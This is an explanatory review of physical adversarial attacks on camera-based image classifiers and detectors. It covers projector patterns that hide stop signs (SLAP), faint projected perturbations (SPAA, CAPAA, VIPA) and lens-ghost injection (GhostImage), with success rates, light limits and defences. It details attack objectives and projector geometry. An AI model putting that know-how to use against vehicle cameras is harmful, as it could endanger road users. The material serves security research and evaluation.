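# Physical and remote perception attacks on camera-based image classifiers, and how they are evaluated

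## How a camera-based classifier sees, and where an attacker can reach it

An image classifier is a model that takes a picture and returns one label for it, such as "stop sign" or "turtle". An object detector draws a box around each object it finds in a scene and gives each box a label and a confidence score. Driver-assistance systems, drones and security cameras use both, sometimes in sequence, with the detector cropping a region and the classifier labelling it. Both receive the scene only as an array of numbers from a camera. An attacker who can alter those numbers from outside, with light, sound or an electromagnetic field, may be able to change the label without touching the software or stored files. Whether that works depends largely on the sensing channel, which is the physical path from the scene through the lens, stabiliser, sensor and readout to the digital image.

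### From scene to label

At dusk, daylight and street lamps illuminate a stop sign as a car approaches. The sign's paint reflects some wavelengths and absorbs others, and the car's camera measures only the reflected light, which depends on both the paint and the illumination. A projector that casts a pattern onto the sign can therefore change its recorded colours much as fresh paint would, although it can only brighten parts of the sign, not darken them.

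The lens bends the reflected light into a sharp image. Each glass surface also reflects a little light, so a strong beam aimed at the lens can bounce between surfaces and produce a bright ghost on the sensor that isn't in the scene. Many cameras also have a stabiliser, which measures shake with small motion sensors and shifts the optics or the image to cancel it. Sound can make those sensors register movement when the camera is still, and the stabiliser then blurs the image by correcting for it.

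Exposure control adjusts how long the sensor gathers light and how strongly the electronics amplify the signal, based on the brightness of the scene. A lamp pointed at the camera causes exposure control to reduce these settings, so the darker parts of the scene appear closer to black.

A camera's sensor is a grid of light-sensitive cells behind the lens. The cells are made of silicon, which responds to near-infrared as well as visible light, so a camera with a weak infrared filter records a near-infrared lamp that a bystander cannot see. Many sensors also use a rolling shutter, which exposes the rows one after another, so a lamp that flickers too fast for the eye to notice can leave stripes across the frame. Amplifiers raise the tiny voltages from the cells, a converter turns them into numbers, and wires carry the numbers onward. These circuits and wires can act as antennas and pick up electromagnetic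 interference.

The image signal processor comes next, before the classifier or detector receives the image. It fills in missing colours, balances them, removes noise, sharpens the image and often compresses it. An attacker cannot send a signal directly into this stage, but the processing can strengthen or erase a perturbation introduced earlier. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023) survey 94 attacks in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* and list the processor and the rolling shutter as the two camera features that attacks had exploited by then.

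### Signals the sensor was never meant to measure

Several of these weaknesses arise because sensor components respond to things their designers did not intend. *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a systematisation of research on sensor security, calls the intended mapping, such as visible light to pixel values, in-band. It calls the security risk from other responses an out-of-band vulnerability.

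An out-of-range vulnerability arises when a sensor receives the kind of signal it is designed to measure, but at an intensity or frequency outside its intended range. Too much light saturates the sensor, so its output stays constant above some input $x_{max}$ and detail is lost. If the frequency is out of range, a filter may fail to block the signal, or sampling may make it appear to have a lower frequency. A converter that takes $f_s$ samples a second records a signal of frequency $f$ that is too fast for that rate as if its frequency were $|f - k f_s|$, where $k$ is the whole number nearest to $f/f_s$. For example, a signal of 1,010 cycles a second, sampled 1,000 times a second, looks like one of 10 cycles a second.

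A cross-field vulnerability makes a sensor respond to a kind of signal it was not designed to measure. Sound can shake a microscopic motion sensor at its natural frequency, and a radio wave can induce a voltage in a wire, most efficiently when the wire is about a quarter of a wavelength long. Across all the sensors that Xiao and colleagues reviewed, lasers that saturate optical sensors worked from beyond ten metres, though holding the beam on a distant target often required a fixed mount. Sound attacks on motion and other non-acoustic sensors worked from at most 7.7 metres, and many attacks with radiated interference worked only within ten centimetres.

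A picture projected onto a sign fits neither type. The camera measures visible light in ordinary amounts, as designed, and the error arises in the model. For this reason, Xiao and colleagues exclude physical adversarial examples from their study, and better shielding or filtering would do little to stop such attacks.

Early experiments on car cameras relied on saturation. In 2015 Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues, in *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors*, shone lamps and a laser at a driver-assistance camera in a laboratory, in darkness and at 250 lux (lux measures the visible light falling on a surface). They explained that a camera is blinded when it cannot reduce its exposure and amplification any further. With the laser on, the checkerboard behind it was no longer visible. They compared brightness histograms with the light off and on, which measures lost information but does not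 show what label a model would return. A year later Yan, Xu and Liu, in *Can You Trust Autonomous Vehicles*, separated jamming, which drowns a sensor in noise, from spoofing, which feeds it a believable false signal. They thought spoofing was feasible for radar and ultrasonic sensors but "extremely difficult" for cameras. A radar detects echoes of its own pulse, which an attacker can imitate, but a camera emits no signal to copy.

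Neural networks tolerate a fair amount of noise, as Xiao and colleagues point out, and the relation between sensor data and model output is too opaque for an attacker to guess which disturbance will produce which error. Successful attacks that control the label therefore usually borrow a technique from work on image files. They treat the physical signal as the unknown in an optimisation problem and use the model's responses to guide the search.

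### Adversarial examples, and what a camera does to them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gives a wrong output. Guesmi and colleagues state the usual problem as a search for the smallest perturbation $\delta$ that changes the output of a classifier $f$ on a picture $x$:

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta) \neq f(x)$$

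The norm $\|\delta\|_p$ measures the size of the change, for example as the largest change to any one pixel. One explanation for why very small changes can be enough to change the classification is that a model combines many thousands of pixel values, so tiny shifts that all push the same way add up. Researchers have not settled on a full explanation.

To test how a camera affects such pictures, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, printed altered and unaltered images, photographed the pages with a phone and gave the cropped photographs to the image classifier Inception v3. They compared three ways of computing the alteration. The fast method takes one step of size $\epsilon$ per pixel in the direction that most increases the model's error. The basic iterative method takes many small steps to increase the error. The least-likely-class method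 also takes small steps, but towards the label that the model had rated least probable. The results below are for $\epsilon = 16$ on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, with 102 randomly chosen images for each method.

| Method | Altered files labelled correctly | Photographs of altered prints labelled correctly | Photographs of unaltered prints labelled correctly | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
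| Fast | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% |
| Least-likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |

The destruction rate is the share of successful adversarial files that the classifier labels correctly again after they are printed and photographed. The attack method that succeeded on nearly every digital file was the least successful after printing. The column for unaltered prints also matters, because the classifier mislabeled 20 to 29% of them.

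Kurakin and colleagues attribute the losses to the subtlety of iterative alterations, which depend on combinations of exact pixel values that a camera does not preserve. In simulation, changes of brightness and contrast had little effect on the altered images, while blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed up to 80 or 90% of the iterative ones. This is roughly what one would expect, since lenses blur, sensors add noise and image processors compress. Picking the files that fooled the model most confidently did not help the basic iterative method, whose destruction rate rose from 40.4 to 60.0%. The test conditions were also gentler than those on a moving car, because the phone pointed almost straight at the page under indoor lighting and printed markers let software straighten each photograph.

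### Putting the camera inside the calculation

One solution is to make the changes larger. In *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022) note that physical perturbations must be strong enough for a sensor to capture, which also makes them easier for people to notice. The other solution is to account for the camera while computing the attack.

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) returned to the print-and-photograph test with changes of between 2 and 16 brightness steps. Perturbations computed on files alone failed again, because printing distorted them and the classifier's accuracy recovered. When the loss, which measures how far the optimiser is from its goal, was computed from the model's prediction on the photographed print, accuracy on the photographs dropped to zero in many cases. The same images were weak attacks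 as digital files. Faint perturbations can therefore work through a camera if the attacker optimises them using photographs of the prints.

Photographing every trial is slow, and it may be impractical for attacks that use light or sound. An attacker can instead use a channel model, which is a mathematical or learned prediction of what the camera will record when the attacker sends a given signal. If the attacker controls a signal $s$, such as a projected pattern or a burst of interference, and the channel model predicts the image $c(x,s)$, the attacker can search over $s$ instead of individual pixels. This limits the search to changes the attacker can produce, but any error in the channel model carries over to the attack.

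Even a perfect prediction for one viewpoint would fail at the next. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced the standard remedy, expectation over transformation. The attacker chooses a distribution $T$ of conditions such as angle, distance, lighting and noise, and minimises the average loss over it:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[L\big(f(t(x+\delta))\big)\big]$$

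Here $t$ is one simulated condition, and $L$ is small when the attacker gets the desired output. If the attacker wants a particular label, $L$ can be the negative logarithm of that label's probability. Minimising this is the same as maximising the log-probability, which is how Athalye and colleagues write the objective. They also subtract a penalty for visible difference, averaged over the same conditions. At each step the optimiser draws a fresh sample of conditions, uses it to estimate the average, and adjusts $\delta$. With a channel model, $c(x,s)$ replaces $x+\delta$.

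The classifier was again Inception v3. It gave the attacker's chosen wrong label in an average of 96.4% of random simulated views for 1,000 altered images, and 83.4% for 200 altered simulated 3D objects. Athalye and colleagues then had two altered objects 3D-printed, a turtle and a baseball, and photographed each 100 times from varied viewpoints. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs and the baseball an espresso in 59. It had labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time.

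Two objects are a small sample, and the method guarantees nothing about conditions outside the chosen distribution. For example, the simulated camera distance for the printed objects varied only between 2.5 and 3.0 units, while a sign becomes many times larger in the camera image as a car approaches it. Athalye and colleagues found that a wider distribution generally requires a larger and more visible perturbation. An average can also hide a run of failures at one angle.

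### What the attacker wants and what the attacker knows

A hiding attack makes a real object go undetected, a creating attack makes an absent object appear, and an altering attack changes an object's label. The first two apply mainly to object detectors. A plain classifier always returns some label for the image it receives, so an attacker can only change which label it returns.

A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs the specific wrong label the attacker chose, while an untargeted attack succeeds if it outputs any wrong label. The two success rates can differ widely within a single experiment. The baseball designed to be classified as espresso received that label in 59% of photographs and another wrong label in 31%, so its untargeted success rate was 90%.

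A white-box attacker knows the model's internals and can calculate directly how each change to the input affects the output. A black-box attacker sees at most the outputs. This attacker can try many signals and keep what works, or prepare the attack on a substitute model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also succeeds against the real model. Kurakin and colleagues showed transfer with a few printed images that fooled a phone app they had not used to make them, though they took no detailed measurements. "Grey-box" has no settled meaning. Guesmi and colleagues use it for transfer attacks, while Wei and colleagues use it for an attacker who knows the model's structure but not its parameters.

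An attacker may know everything about a neural network and nothing about the camera, or the reverse, so a claim that an attack is "black-box" can refer to either. Xiao and colleagues apply the term to the sensor. They call saturating a sensor with a laser "black-box" because it requires no details of the hardware, and they call most acoustic and electromagnetic injection "white-box" because the attacker has to find the frequencies to which the device responds.

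### Three ways in, and the printed sticker

Remote attacks differ in where they act. Some change how an object or surface looks, by projecting a pattern onto the object or a false picture onto a road or wall. Others send light into the camera, where it forms ghosts, stripes or patches of colour. A third group targets the camera's hardware, using sound to disturb the stabiliser or electromagnetic interference to disturb the sensor's electronics. These groups can overlap, since light from a flickering lamp may reach the camera directly or after reflecting off the object.

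A printed sticker also changes how an object looks, but it stays in place and needs no power or nearby operator. It affects every camera that passes, and a road crew can find, photograph and remove it. A remote attacker can switch the signal on for one car and off for the next, leaving no mark on the sign. However, the source has to be within range for as long as the error must last, and light has to be aimed and be strong enough to show up against other light in the scene. Guesmi and colleagues rate light-based attacks as quick to launch and hard to notice, but weaker in bright surroundings, which seriously limits their use against cars by day.

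## Adversarial patterns projected onto a stop sign

*SLAP* (Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues, 2021), short for "short-lived adversarial perturbations", tested whether a pattern projected onto a stop sign can keep a neural network from recognising the sign. This is a hiding attack against an object detector and an untargeted attack against an image classifier, where any label other than "stop sign" will do. The main experiments assume a white-box attacker. The paper repeated them at five levels of ambient light, and those measurements show most clearly where the attack stops working.

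### The colours a projector can produce on a sign

Leaving out many details, the value that a camera records for a point on the sign, in colour channel $c$ (red, green or blue), is roughly

$$I_c \approx k\,\rho_c\,(A_c + P_c), \qquad P_c \geq 0$$

where $\rho_c$ is the share of light that the paint reflects, $A_c$ is the ambient light, $P_c$ is the light from the projector, and $k$ stands for the camera's exposure and amplification. Since $P_c$ cannot be negative, the projector cannot turn red paint black at a given exposure. A black sticker can do this because it covers the paint with a surface for which $\rho_c$ is close to zero.

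The paint also limits which colours the attacker can add. Red paint absorbs most blue and green light, so a blue beam changes it little, while the white letters reflect red, green and blue light and can turn blue. Lovisotto and colleagues measured this difference and found that the red areas produced only shades of red.

The recorded colour depends on the projector's strength and distance, the ambient light, the camera's exposure and the sign's material. An attacker may not know all of these, so Lovisotto and colleagues measured their combined effect by filming the sign while they projected 27 plain colours onto it in turn, using three levels each of red, green and blue. The camera took a few frames to settle after each change, so they left a pause without projection between colours. They also took the median of ten frames to suppress sensor noise.

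They then grouped the sign's pixels by their original colour and averaged what the camera recorded for each group. Each measurement links a surface colour $c_s$ and a projected colour $c_p$ to a recorded colour $c_o$. A small neural network $\mathcal{P}$ with two hidden layers learned to predict the recorded colour from the other two, by minimising the total error

$$\sum_{c_s,\,c_p} \big\| \mathcal{P}(c_s, c_p) - c_o^{(s,p)} \big\|_1$$

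This network, the attack's channel model, had an error below 1% per colour channel at every light level. Because it is differentiable, an optimiser can work backwards from the classifier's output, through the predicted colours, to the picture the projector should show. Lovisotto and colleagues fitted the model with one camera and tested the attack with another, so their success rates reflect some mismatch between cameras. The model predicts only colour, which is enough for a flat sign. On a curved object, the attacker would also have to predict how the surface distorts the pattern.

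### What the optimiser minimises

The full loss, lightly simplified in notation, is

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T,\, m \sim M}\Big[ J\big(f(t + m \cdot \mathcal{P}(x,w))\big) \Big] + \lambda \,\big\| \mathcal{P}(x,w) - x \big\|_p + \mathrm{TV}(w)$$

Here $x$ is a picture of the clean sign and $w$ is the picture sent to the projector, so $\mathcal{P}(x,w)$ is the predicted appearance of the sign with the projection on it. The transformation $m$ resizes, tilts or brightens this predicted sign, and the program pastes it into a road scene $t$. The model under attack is $f$.

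The function $J$ is the score the attacker wants to reduce. For an image classifier, it is the probability of the label "stop sign". For an object detector, it is the sum of the stop-sign probabilities over all the boxes, because the detector still finds the sign if even one box has a high probability. The average over $t$ and $m$ is expectation over transformation, described in the previous section. Lovisotto and colleagues varied the viewing angle by up to 30 degrees, the rotation by up to 5 degrees, and the size of the sign from 25 to 90 pixels. They drew the sign on its post because the post helps a detector recognise it. The optimiser also took an extra step on the worst-performing fifth of the simulated batches, because a good average can hide persistent failures.

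The middle term penalises the difference between the sign's recorded appearance with and without the projection, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to fooling the model. A strong blue light that hardly changes how the red paint looks in the recording therefore incurs only a small penalty.

The last term, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring parts of the projected picture. It discourages fine detail, which a camera would blur away. For the same reason, Lovisotto and colleagues divided the picture into a 25 by 25 grid and gave each cell a single colour. At the smallest simulated size, one cell covers about one pixel of the camera image.

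### Success at five light levels

Lovisotto and colleagues set up a real stop sign, 60 centimetres across, in a lecture theatre and filmed it with a phone from 1 to 12 metres away and up to 30 degrees to either side. They tested two object detectors, Yolov3 and Mask-RCNN, on the whole frame, and two traffic-sign classifiers, Gtsrb-CNN and Lisa-CNN, on only a cut-out of the sign. A person marked the sign at the start and tracking software then followed it, so the classifier tests assume that an earlier stage has already found the sign.

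The attack success rate is the share of frames in which the model did not report a stop sign. Each condition has at least 3,438 frames, but neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so they are not independent trials. The detector rates below come from the paper's transfer tests, and the classifier rates come from its tests of defences.

| Ambient light | Projected white light ÷ ambient light | Yolov3 | Mask-RCNN | Gtsrb-CNN | Lisa-CNN |
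|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 6.7 | 100.0% | 97.1% | 99.96% | 100.00% |
| 180 lux | 4.4 | 99.9% | 91.0% | 90.53% | 99.95% |
| 300 lux | 2.7 | 96.5% | 14.0% | 56.51% | 99.81% |
| 440 lux | 1.8 | 49.5% | 3.3% | 56.34% | 98.44% |
| 600 lux | 1.3 | 17.8% | 0.4% | 12.79% | 69.05% |

In dim light the attack worked almost every time on all four models. At 600 lux it rarely worked against Mask-RCNN but still succeeded in more than two thirds of frames against Lisa-CNN. Lovisotto and colleagues noticed that Mask-RCNN sometimes recognised a stop sign from its octagonal outline alone, which a pattern projected onto the face of the sign doesn't change. Mask-RCNN was more robust but slower than Yolov3, taking about 300 milliseconds per frame compared with 22.

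The second column explains most of the decline. The projector could put at most about 800 lux of white light on the sign. At 120 lux of ambient light, a fully lit cell received 920 lux and an unlit one 120, so the lit cell was nearly eight times as bright. At 600 lux, the cells received 1,400 and 600 lux, a ratio of 2.3. On a sunny day, which Lovisotto and colleagues put at about 18,000 lux, the same projector would brighten a cell by only 4.4%. Matching the 120-lux ratio in that sunlight would take 120,000 lux of projected light, 150 times what this projector delivered.

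The attack declined in brighter light because the projector could no longer produce the colours it needed. Between 120 and 600 lux, the loss that the optimiser reached for Gtsrb-CNN rose from 0.01 to 9.12, so the attack was already failing in simulation. An error in the colour model is an unlikely cause, since the model's prediction error fell from 0.020 to 0.011 over the same range.

Lovisotto and colleagues conclude that an attacker would need ambient light below about 400 lux, which they associate with a clear sky at sunrise or sunset or with a dark overcast day. The limit is lower for Mask-RCNN and Gtsrb-CNN, as the rates at 300 lux show. Distance also limits the attack, because a beam spreads as it travels. The test projector stood two metres from the sign. The researchers calculate that a stronger projector with a narrower beam could deliver the same 800 lux from 7.5 metres, and that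 the most powerful one they considered could do so from 13 metres.

### The road test

The outdoor test took place on a private road shortly before sunset, when the light at the sign had dropped to about 120 lux. A car with its headlights on approached at 10 to 15 kilometres an hour while a phone inside it filmed the sign. Lovisotto and colleagues reused the patterns they had computed indoors for 120 lux and did not measure the colours again. Both sign classifiers failed in every frame, and the two detectors missed the sign in over 77% of frames.

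The reuse of the patterns is the more important part of this result, because an attacker could prepare a set for different light levels in advance and switch between them. However, the test covered a narrow range of conditions. The recording covers the approach from about 18 metres to 7, where the sign left the picture, and this takes roughly three to four seconds at those speeds. The projector again stood about two metres in front of the sign. Lovisotto and colleagues found that dipped headlights made no noticeable difference but expect full beams to weaken the pattern. For the detectors, up to 23% of frames still contained a correct detection, and a car that stores each sign it detects might need only a few of those frames.

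### Transfer to other models

Lovisotto and colleagues measured transfer by running the filmed frames through every other model and through Google Vision, a commercial image-recognition service whose internals are secret. These are the success rates at 120 lux.

| Pattern computed for | Yolov3 | Mask-RCNN | Gtsrb-CNN | Lisa-CNN | Google Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yolov3 | 100.0% | 73.4% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 100.0% |
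| Mask-RCNN | 98.7% | 97.1% | 0.0% | 15.5% | 100.0% |
| Gtsrb-CNN | 40.5% | 37.0% | 99.9% | 51.4% | 72.4% |
| Lisa-CNN | 29.4% | 28.1% | 6.8% | 100.0% | 77.1% |

Patterns transferred well between the two detectors but poorly from the detectors to the sign classifiers. Transfer needed more favourable light than a white-box attack. At 300 lux, the pattern made for Yolov3 worked in 96.5% of frames against Yolov3 but in only 3.6% against Mask-RCNN.

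The perfect scores against Google Vision may overstate the attack's effect. Lovisotto and colleagues tested one frame in thirty and left out every frame from beyond six metres, because the service missed the sign in most of those even when it was clean. At 600 lux, the Lisa-CNN pattern fooled Yolov3 in no frames and Mask-RCNN in 0.9%, yet Google Vision missed the sign in 15.8%, and the projection may not have caused all of those misses.

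A similar doubt affects one row of the light-level results. At 440 lux, the patterns for Yolov3 and Mask-RCNN made Gtsrb-CNN fail in 40.3% and 41.1% of frames, almost as often as the pattern computed for Gtsrb-CNN in the same set of tests (43.7%). At 120 lux, the two detector patterns never fooled this classifier. A weaker projection would not be expected to transfer better, and a simpler explanation is that Gtsrb-CNN handled the 440-lux recordings poorly whatever the projector showed. Checking this would require the baseline error rate, the share of the same frames that a model gets wrong with no attack. Lovisotto and colleagues report it for 180 lux, where the models did well apart from a few errors by Lisa-CNN. The transfer tests also give somewhat lower white-box rates than the table of light levels above, for example 7.2% instead of 12.79% for Gtsrb-CNN at 600 lux. These discrepancies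 are much smaller than the decline with light, but large enough that the second decimal place means little.

### Three defences

One of the defences Lovisotto and colleagues tried, *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018), was designed for stickers. It relies on the fact that an adversarial patch is small and works on almost any picture. The program finds the regions that most influenced the model's label, pastes each one onto a set of harmless test images, and counts how many of these now receive the suspicious label. A large region can cause errors merely by covering what is underneath, so the program also pastes a version filled with random noise and records how confident the model remains. A patch is recognisable because its content changes most labels, while the noise version leaves the model confident. The program learns the normal range of both measurements from clean images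 alone, so it needs no examples of attacks.

SentiNet detected 96.22% of attacks on average across several kinds of patch and hidden trigger, and accepted 95.36% of clean images. Chou and colleagues also filmed a banana beside a printed patch that fooled the classifier in all 541 frames, and SentiNet flagged 93.7% of those frames. SentiNet added an estimated 2.5 seconds per image, which would be slow for a moving car.

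SentiNet is not designed to detect a projection that covers a whole sign. The sign fills most of the cut-out given to the classifier, so the influential region is large and blocks most of any test image it is pasted onto. The noise version then disrupts classification to a similar degree, and the measurements resemble those of an ordinary large object. Chou and colleagues had shown that an attacker who can alter the entire image can forge the map of influential regions, and they excluded such attackers from their threat model. Lovisotto and colleagues found in their tests that SentiNet failed to detect between 93% and 100% of frames with a projection. They had replaced its method of finding influential regions with a more precise one because the original produced masks too coarse for these small classifiers.

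The other two defences change how the classifier handles its input. Input randomisation resizes and pads each picture at random before classifying it, to try to disrupt a finely tuned pattern. Adversarial training adds altered images to the training data with their correct labels. Lovisotto and colleagues made these images with the one-step fast method that Kurakin and colleagues used for their printed pictures. The table gives the attack success rates for three of the five light levels.

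| Classifier and light | No defence | Input randomisation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gtsrb-CNN, 120 lux | 99.96% | 99.55% | 20.23% |
| Gtsrb-CNN, 300 lux | 56.51% | 86.78% | 48.18% |
| Gtsrb-CNN, 600 lux | 12.79% | 51.37% | 10.91% |
| Lisa-CNN, 120 lux | 100.00% | 100.00% | 0.06% |
| Lisa-CNN, 300 lux | 99.81% | 99.98% | 0.00% |
| Lisa-CNN, 600 lux | 69.05% | 95.71% | 0.04% |

Randomisation did not help, which makes sense because the pattern had already been optimised to withstand changes in size and position. In brighter light, randomisation made the results worse. Lovisotto and colleagues attribute this to the classifiers' original training, which had not included enough variation in size and position, so resizing alone caused errors.

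Adversarial training looks far better, and it lowers accuracy on ordinary test images by less than 0.4 percentage points. This result calls for caution because Lovisotto and colleagues computed the patterns for the original classifiers and then showed them to the retrained ones, which tests only whether the attack transfers. They acknowledge that they evaluated an adaptive defender but no adaptive adversary, and an attacker who optimised against the retrained classifier might do much better.

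The other reason is that retraining of any kind seems to have helped. The paper's extended results include classifiers that Lovisotto and colleagues retrained from scratch without adversarial images. The Lisa-CNN retrained this way resisted every pattern, as did the adversarially trained one. Two of the paper's tables label the retrained versions of Gtsrb-CNN in opposite ways, but whichever table is right, the version trained without adversarial images failed in at most 16.1% of frames at 120 lux. Much of the protection may therefore come from using a different network from the one the attacker had prepared for. Lovisotto and colleagues published their code and data, which passed the artifact evaluation at the USENIX Security conference, so others could run the missing test.

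### Making the projection harder to see

The patterns projected onto the stop sign were clearly visible. At about the same time, Huang and Ling (2020), in *SPAA*, tried to make a projected pattern too faint to notice. They attacked image classifiers that recognise everyday objects, with the projector and camera about 1.5 metres from the object.

Huang and Ling's channel model predicts the whole camera image instead of one colour at a time. One part of the network learns where each projector pixel lands in the image, and another learns how the light changes the colours there. A mask marks areas the projector cannot reach, such as shadows. Huang and Ling trained the network separately for each scene on 500 pairs of projected and photographed images.

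At each step, the optimiser then strengthens the attack if the model's confidence in the wrong label is below 0.9 or the visible change is still below a chosen size. Otherwise it makes the change smaller. The confidence threshold is high because the real photograph never quite matches the prediction, and a pattern that barely works in simulation tends to fail on the object. Huang and Ling also tried minimising a weighted sum of the two objectives, as *SLAP* does, and found that it worked less well.

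The experiment included ten targeted attacks and one untargeted attack in each of 13 scenes. At the faintest setting, the targeted attacks succeeded in 41.5% of cases on Inception v3, 69.2% on VGG-16 and 73.1% on ResNet-18. The strongest setting nearly doubled the measured change to the picture and raised these rates to 76.9%, 94.6% and 97.7%. Untargeted attacks succeeded in at least 11 of the 13 scenes on every classifier, even at the faintest setting.

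For comparison, Huang and Ling first computed an ordinary adversarial image file, then looked for a projection that would reproduce it. At a similar level of visible change, this method had targeted success rates of only 20% to 41%. In one scene, the image file included a pattern inside a bucket's shadow, where the projector's light could not reach.

Huang and Ling assessed how stealthy the attack is by measuring the difference between the scene under the adversarial pattern and the same scene under a plain grey projection. The grey light gives the camera enough illumination and lets the attack darken some places by projecting less light there. An observer who knows how the object looks without the projector would see a larger change than these measurements record. Huang and Ling list sensitivity to ambient light as a limitation of the method.

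### One pattern for several classifiers and viewpoints

Huang and Ling computed each pattern for one classifier and one camera position. In *CAPAA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) added up the losses of three known classifiers to compute a single pattern meant to fool all three. They also used maps of the regions the classifiers rely on to concentrate the pattern there. A pattern on the object usually stays in view when the camera moves, while one in the background may disappear behind the object.

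They photographed ten objects, each from the original position, from 15 and 30 degrees to either side, and with the lens zoomed slightly in and out. The untargeted success rate averaged 82.02%, compared with 64.68% for Huang and Ling's method, which had the advantage of a separate pattern for each classifier. Removing the maps of influential regions made the change to the picture larger at most settings but left the success rate at 82.02%, so the improvement in success came from the joint loss.

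Li and colleagues call their method "classifier-agnostic" in the title, but this holds mainly for the classifiers included in the calculation. On four others, success rates ranged from 29.29% to 58.21%, only two to four percentage points above the older method. They also point out that the method still depends on camera position because it optimises for a single view.

Han, Deng and Huang addressed this in *VIPA* (2026). They photograph an object from 18 positions under several projections and build a three-dimensional model of it from thousands of small flat patches, each with its own position, colour and roughness. The model can predict how a projection will look from any direction. For an untargeted attack the optimiser then minimises

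$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}} = \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{v \in V} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \omega_k \, z^{(k)}\big(\hat{I}_{w,v}\big)$$

where $\hat{I}_{w,v}$ is the predicted picture from viewpoint $v$ under the projection $w$, $z^{(k)}$ is the score that classifier $k$ gives to the true label before conversion to a probability, and $\omega_k$ is the weight of that classifier. With a single viewpoint in $V$, this is the joint loss of Li and colleagues.

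The test used five scenes, three classifiers and 20 new viewpoints per scene. Han and colleagues report a success rate averaged over scenes, viewpoints, classifiers and three pattern strengths.

| Method | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and Ling, one pattern per classifier | 58.33% | 7.22% |
| Li and colleagues, one pattern for all | 56.89% | 18.78% |
| Han and colleagues, one pattern for all | 74.89% | 32.00% |

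A separate experiment on three other scenes supports the explanation that the additional viewpoints cause the gain. As the number of views used in optimisation increased from one to 18, the untargeted success rate rose steadily from 50.74% to 90.93%, and the targeted rate rose from 10.18% to 51.48%. The full method scored 16 percentage points higher on these three scenes than on the original five, almost as much as its lead over Li and colleagues in the main test. With so few scenes, the choice of objects affects the result about as much as the choice of method.

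The untargeted rate may also include errors that the projection did not cause. Han and colleagues define the true label as the label a classifier gives the clean object from most viewpoints. If the classifier already gives the clean object a different label from an unusual angle, that view counts as a successful attack.

Targeted attacks remain difficult even with a three-dimensional model. All the methods failed to make the classifiers label a teddy bear as sunscreen. Dark objects were also hard to attack because they reflect little of the projected light, and so were leafy plants, because parts of the plant block the camera's view of other parts. Computing a pattern took 30 to 45 minutes, and even a slight movement of the object could misalign the projection and mean starting over.

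A stop sign is in some ways an easier target than these objects because it is flat, reflective and fixed in place. But in the scene for which Han and colleagues list distances, the camera was never more than 75 centimetres from the object. Both newer studies varied the viewpoint and the classifier but not the ambient light. A better optimiser does not change the ratio of projected to ambient light, and a fainter pattern has less contrast to lose as the surroundings get brighter.

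## Light aimed into the lens to create ghost images

Light projected onto a sign scatters in all directions, and only a small part of it reaches the camera. An attacker who points the projector at the camera avoids that loss and doesn't need to illuminate the sign. *GhostImage* (Man, Li and Gerdes, 2020) presents such an attack, which uses the ghosts that a strong light leaves in a picture. Its full title includes the term "remote perception attacks" because the attacker touches neither the object nor the camera, and the false information first appears inside the lens.

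Man and colleagues attacked image classifiers and assumed that an object detector had already cropped the part of the picture containing the ghost. They also showed one picture in which the detector YOLOv3 found a stop sign that existed only as a ghost.

### How a ghost lands on an object

Ghost images appear away from the light that causes them, so an attacker can make a yield sign appear over a stop sign with a projector placed off to the side. If the attacker projected the yield sign directly into the camera without using ghosts, the projector would have to be in line with the stop sign, where it would block the camera's view. Man and colleagues prove that adding a lens between the projector and the camera does not solve this problem.

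Light that bounces between lens surfaces forms a patch shaped like the aperture, the opening that limits the light, so a six-sided aperture produces hexagons. Different reflection paths produce different ghosts, and some remain visible when the lamp is outside the picture.

An ordinary lamp produces a ghost of one colour. Man and colleagues found that a projector can produce a ghost containing a small picture, because its beam consists of many separately coloured pixels and several of them can appear in the same ghost.

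To predict its position, they moved a torch around in front of the camera and recorded where the torch and its ghosts appeared. The two always lay on a straight line through the centre of the picture, with their distances from the centre in a fixed ratio $r$. If $O$ is the centre, $A$ the lamp and $G$ the ghost, then

$$G = O - \frac{A - O}{r}$$

For a ghost with $r = 2$, a projector that appears 300 pixels to the right of the image centre produces a ghost 150 pixels to the left. The attacker uses the sign's position to solve for $A$, the projector's pixel position, then converts it into a real-world direction with a geometric model of the camera. The projector can stand at many points along that direction. Keeping it aligned as a car approaches is harder, because if the sign drifts ten pixels to the right in the image, the projector has to move twenty pixels to the left.

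### How much detail fits into a ghost

Only a small part of the projector's beam forms the ghost. If the beam contains $P_O$ pixels and covers an area $S_O$ when it reaches the camera, and the part that forms the ghost has area $S_f$, the ghost contains $P_f = P_O S_f / S_O$ projector pixels. The beam widens in proportion to the distance $d$, so $S_O$ grows with $d^2$ and

$$P_f \propto \frac{1}{d^2}$$

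A projector lens with a narrower beam puts more pixels into the ghost.

In their main experiments, Man and colleagues used grids of 32 by 32 cells at one metre, then 16 by 16, 8 by 8, 4 by 4 and 2 by 2 at two, three, four and five metres. They say these sizes follow from the formula, but starting from 32 cells a side at one metre, it gives 16, about 11, 8 and about 6 at the longer distances. The tests from three metres onwards therefore used coarser patterns than the geometry requires, and may understate what an attacker could do at those distances.

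### Exposure, brightness and colour

The camera's automatic exposure responds to the projector by recording the whole scene darker. Man and colleagues filmed a piece of white paper beside a ghost while they varied the projector's output, and fitted the dimming factor

$$\gamma(I) = \frac{I_{\text{env}}}{I + I_{\text{env}}}$$

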